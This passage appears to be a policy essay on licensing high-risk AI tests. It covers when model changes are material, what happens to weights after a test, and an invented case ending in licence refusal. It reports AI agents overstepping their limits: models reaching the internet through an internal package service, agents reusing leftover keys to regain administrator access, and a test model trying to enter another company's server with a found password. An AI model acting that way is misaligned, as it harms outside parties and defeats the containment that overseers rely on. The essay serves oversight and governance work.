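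Anthropic's own policy requires it to publish a discussion of risk when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview met this description. But the model had reached the top of the scale on many of the company's most objective tests, and Anthropic admitted that its conclusions about capability increasingly relied on subjective judgement.

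A licence could instead treat a change as material if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Can the model now reach a computer, service or person that the application did not list?
- Has the developer removed or weakened a safeguard, or an instruction that limits what the model does?
- Does the new version score above a ceiling, set in the licence, on a fixed set of dangerous tasks?

The question about safeguards matters because safeguards can change while the weights stay the same. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a digital fingerprint of the weights would be the same for both.

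The developer would measure the score in strict isolation before using the new version in the test. Suppose the approved version solves 40% of a set of 400 independent break-in tasks, and the ceiling is 45%. A new version with the same ability would exceed the ceiling by chance about 2% of the time, while one whose true success rate had risen to 50% would score below it about 3% of the time. The ceiling must stay where it was when the authority approved the test. If it rose with each version, ten updates that each added two percentage points could take the model from 40% to 60% without a new application.

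The table applies these questions to the repaired model in the invented case.

| Change | What the developer finds | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Two more days of training on software tasks | The score rises from 40% to 42%, with the same tools and safeguards | Not material; the developer notifies the authority and starts the test again from the first stage |
| A tool that downloads software packages through a company server | The weights are the same, but the application did not list the server | Material; the model may not use the tool until the authority approves it |
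| A new system prompt (the standing instructions for every task), without the line that tells the model to stay within the customer's systems | The score does not change | Material, because the developer has removed a limit |

The extra training would have been material if the score had risen to 52%. Even without that rise, the developer has to start again, because the ceiling measures only ability, and training can also make a model more willing to misuse abilities it already had. The developer cannot combine clean tasks from the old and new versions, because they are evidence about different models.

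Even a download tool can be risky. In 2026, OpenAI's models reached the internet through an internal service that the company had provided for installing software packages. The prompt can matter just as much, because the instructions and software around OpenAI's model accounted for a hundredfold difference in its tendency to attack infrastructure. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would not be a material change, so an official could sensibly let the task count continue.

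### Four endings, and what happens to the model

A test can end because the model complies, the model needs a redesign, the developer gives up, or the authority revokes the licence.

| Ending | What the developer may do next | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance shown | Seek release of the exact version and safeguards it tested | The developer keeps the version that passed and deletes or seals the others |
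| Redesign | Train a new version and apply to test it | The developer may train from them, but may not run the failed version with tools |
| Abandonment | Nothing more with this model | The developer seals one copy for a fixed period, then deletes it |
| Revocation | Appeal, or apply again once it has fixed the cause | The developer seals every copy at once, and deletes them only with the authority's agreement |

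OpenAI's handling of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack shows what sealing a model involves. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and any models derived from it. It moved the saved versions of the model family into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. On 28 July, OpenAI announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". OpenAI decides case by case whether its models may return to use, and neither account mentions deleting this one.

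Keeping a copy of the model for a while is useful because investigators may need to run it to understand an incident, and victims may need evidence for a claim. But somebody could steal a sealed copy, and a company short of money or behind its rivals might be tempted to reopen it. Keeping one sealed copy for two years, with the key split so that the developer and the authority must both agree to open it, seems a reasonable compromise. Destroying the key after two years would make every copy encrypted with it useless, including forgotten backups. Unencrypted copies would still work, and no inspector can prove that none exist, so the developer's record of copies has to be complete and accurate from the start.

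The data need separate rules. The developer should keep the logs, but restrict access to any working attacks and delete them once the owners of the affected software have fixed the flaws. It should not train other models on the test model's output without permission, because those models might learn the same fault. It should also rebuild the test environment to remove anything the agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used them to regain administrator access.

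The closest real case to a licence revocation is the American export-control order of 12 June 2026, although it ended a release rather than a test. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. and that the letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic argued that one narrow way round the safeguards did not justify a recall, and that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Access returned in stages over about three weeks. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its models before release. An authority may have to revoke a test licence just as quickly, but the order should still state which condition the developer broke and how it can regain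 the licence.

### When licences are too narrow or too slow

If the authority treats every repair as a new test, a developer that tries 12 versions in turn and waits 30 days for each will spend almost a year waiting. A licence for a family of versions, with a one-day check on each, would cut the wait to 12 days.

Delay also harms people outside the company. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. A six-month queue for tests would have taken at least half of the time defenders had to prepare.

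If the authority is slow, developers can move tests elsewhere, as Uber did when it took its cars from California to Arizona, run them without telling anyone, or decide not to test. Not testing may be the worst result if the model is already in use inside the company, because staff would then rely on a system whose faults nobody had looked for. The authority would have trouble noticing any of this, because a fall in applications could also mean that developers had fewer faulty models.

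Voluntary government testing is a poor replacement for a licence because it would not bind a developer that wanted to run a dangerous test. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government two or three weeks to examine a model before general release. They doubted that the president had the power to require this, but thought companies would agree to a short window with a fixed end to avoid blame for cyberattacks and head off stricter rules. They are probably right that companies cooperate more readily when they know how long a review will take.

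A sensible licence would strictly limit what the model can reach and who relies on its work, but place few limits on the research itself. Inside an approved facility, the developer should be free to change the tasks, repeat runs and try other repairs without asking permission, as long as it stays within the caps and makes no material change. Officials would then spend their time on decisions that affect outsiders.

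### The decision in the invented case

The authority grants the developer a three-month licence. It covers 5,000 tasks for the old model and 30,000 for the repaired one, in a certified facility that lets through about 1 harmful action in 1,000. The repaired model may also attempt 1,500 tasks with its outer safeguards off. Each part of the repaired model's test ends the first time the model attempts a harmful action in that part. The authority refuses the developer's request that the licence cover all later versions.

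The authority approves the test because safer tests cannot answer the question. The repaired model has already passed the replayed tasks, and both versions rarely recognise the new tasks as tests. The old model should make about ten harmful attempts and the repaired one at most two, which puts the chance of an escape at about 1.2%. The authority accepts this risk, though it is not negligible, because the developer has insurance for the worst credible outcome and the cloud company hosting the test has agreed to the risk.

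The old model makes nine harmful attempts, which shows that the tasks still provoke the fault. The repaired model completes the first stage and the run without outer safeguards. Then, on task 18,200 of the main run, it tries to enter another company's server with a password it found in a customer's files. The first barrier blocks the attempt, and the test ends.

The developer asks to continue the test to 47,400 tasks, under the rule that allows one failure. It also asks to let its engineers use the repaired model for their own coding, since it is much safer than the old one.

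The authority refuses both requests, closes the licence and finds that the model needs a redesign. Before the test began, the developer chose the rule that allows no failures, and it cannot switch after seeing one. The repair has clearly helped, because a model with the old fault rate would almost never complete 18,199 tasks without a failure. But at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 6,100, which is above the legal limit of 1 in 10,000. Coding work would also give the model real passwords and access to real servers, without the containment that made the test acceptable.

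A rule that allows no failures often rejects models that comply, and the authority may be rejecting one here. It therefore tells the developer it can apply again with a new version and a longer plan, which would allow one failure in 47,400 fresh tasks. The new application must list this result. In the meantime, the developer may train from the repaired model's weights but may not run that model with tools. It has 15 days to seal one copy of the old model, delete the rest and give the authority a signed record of every copy.
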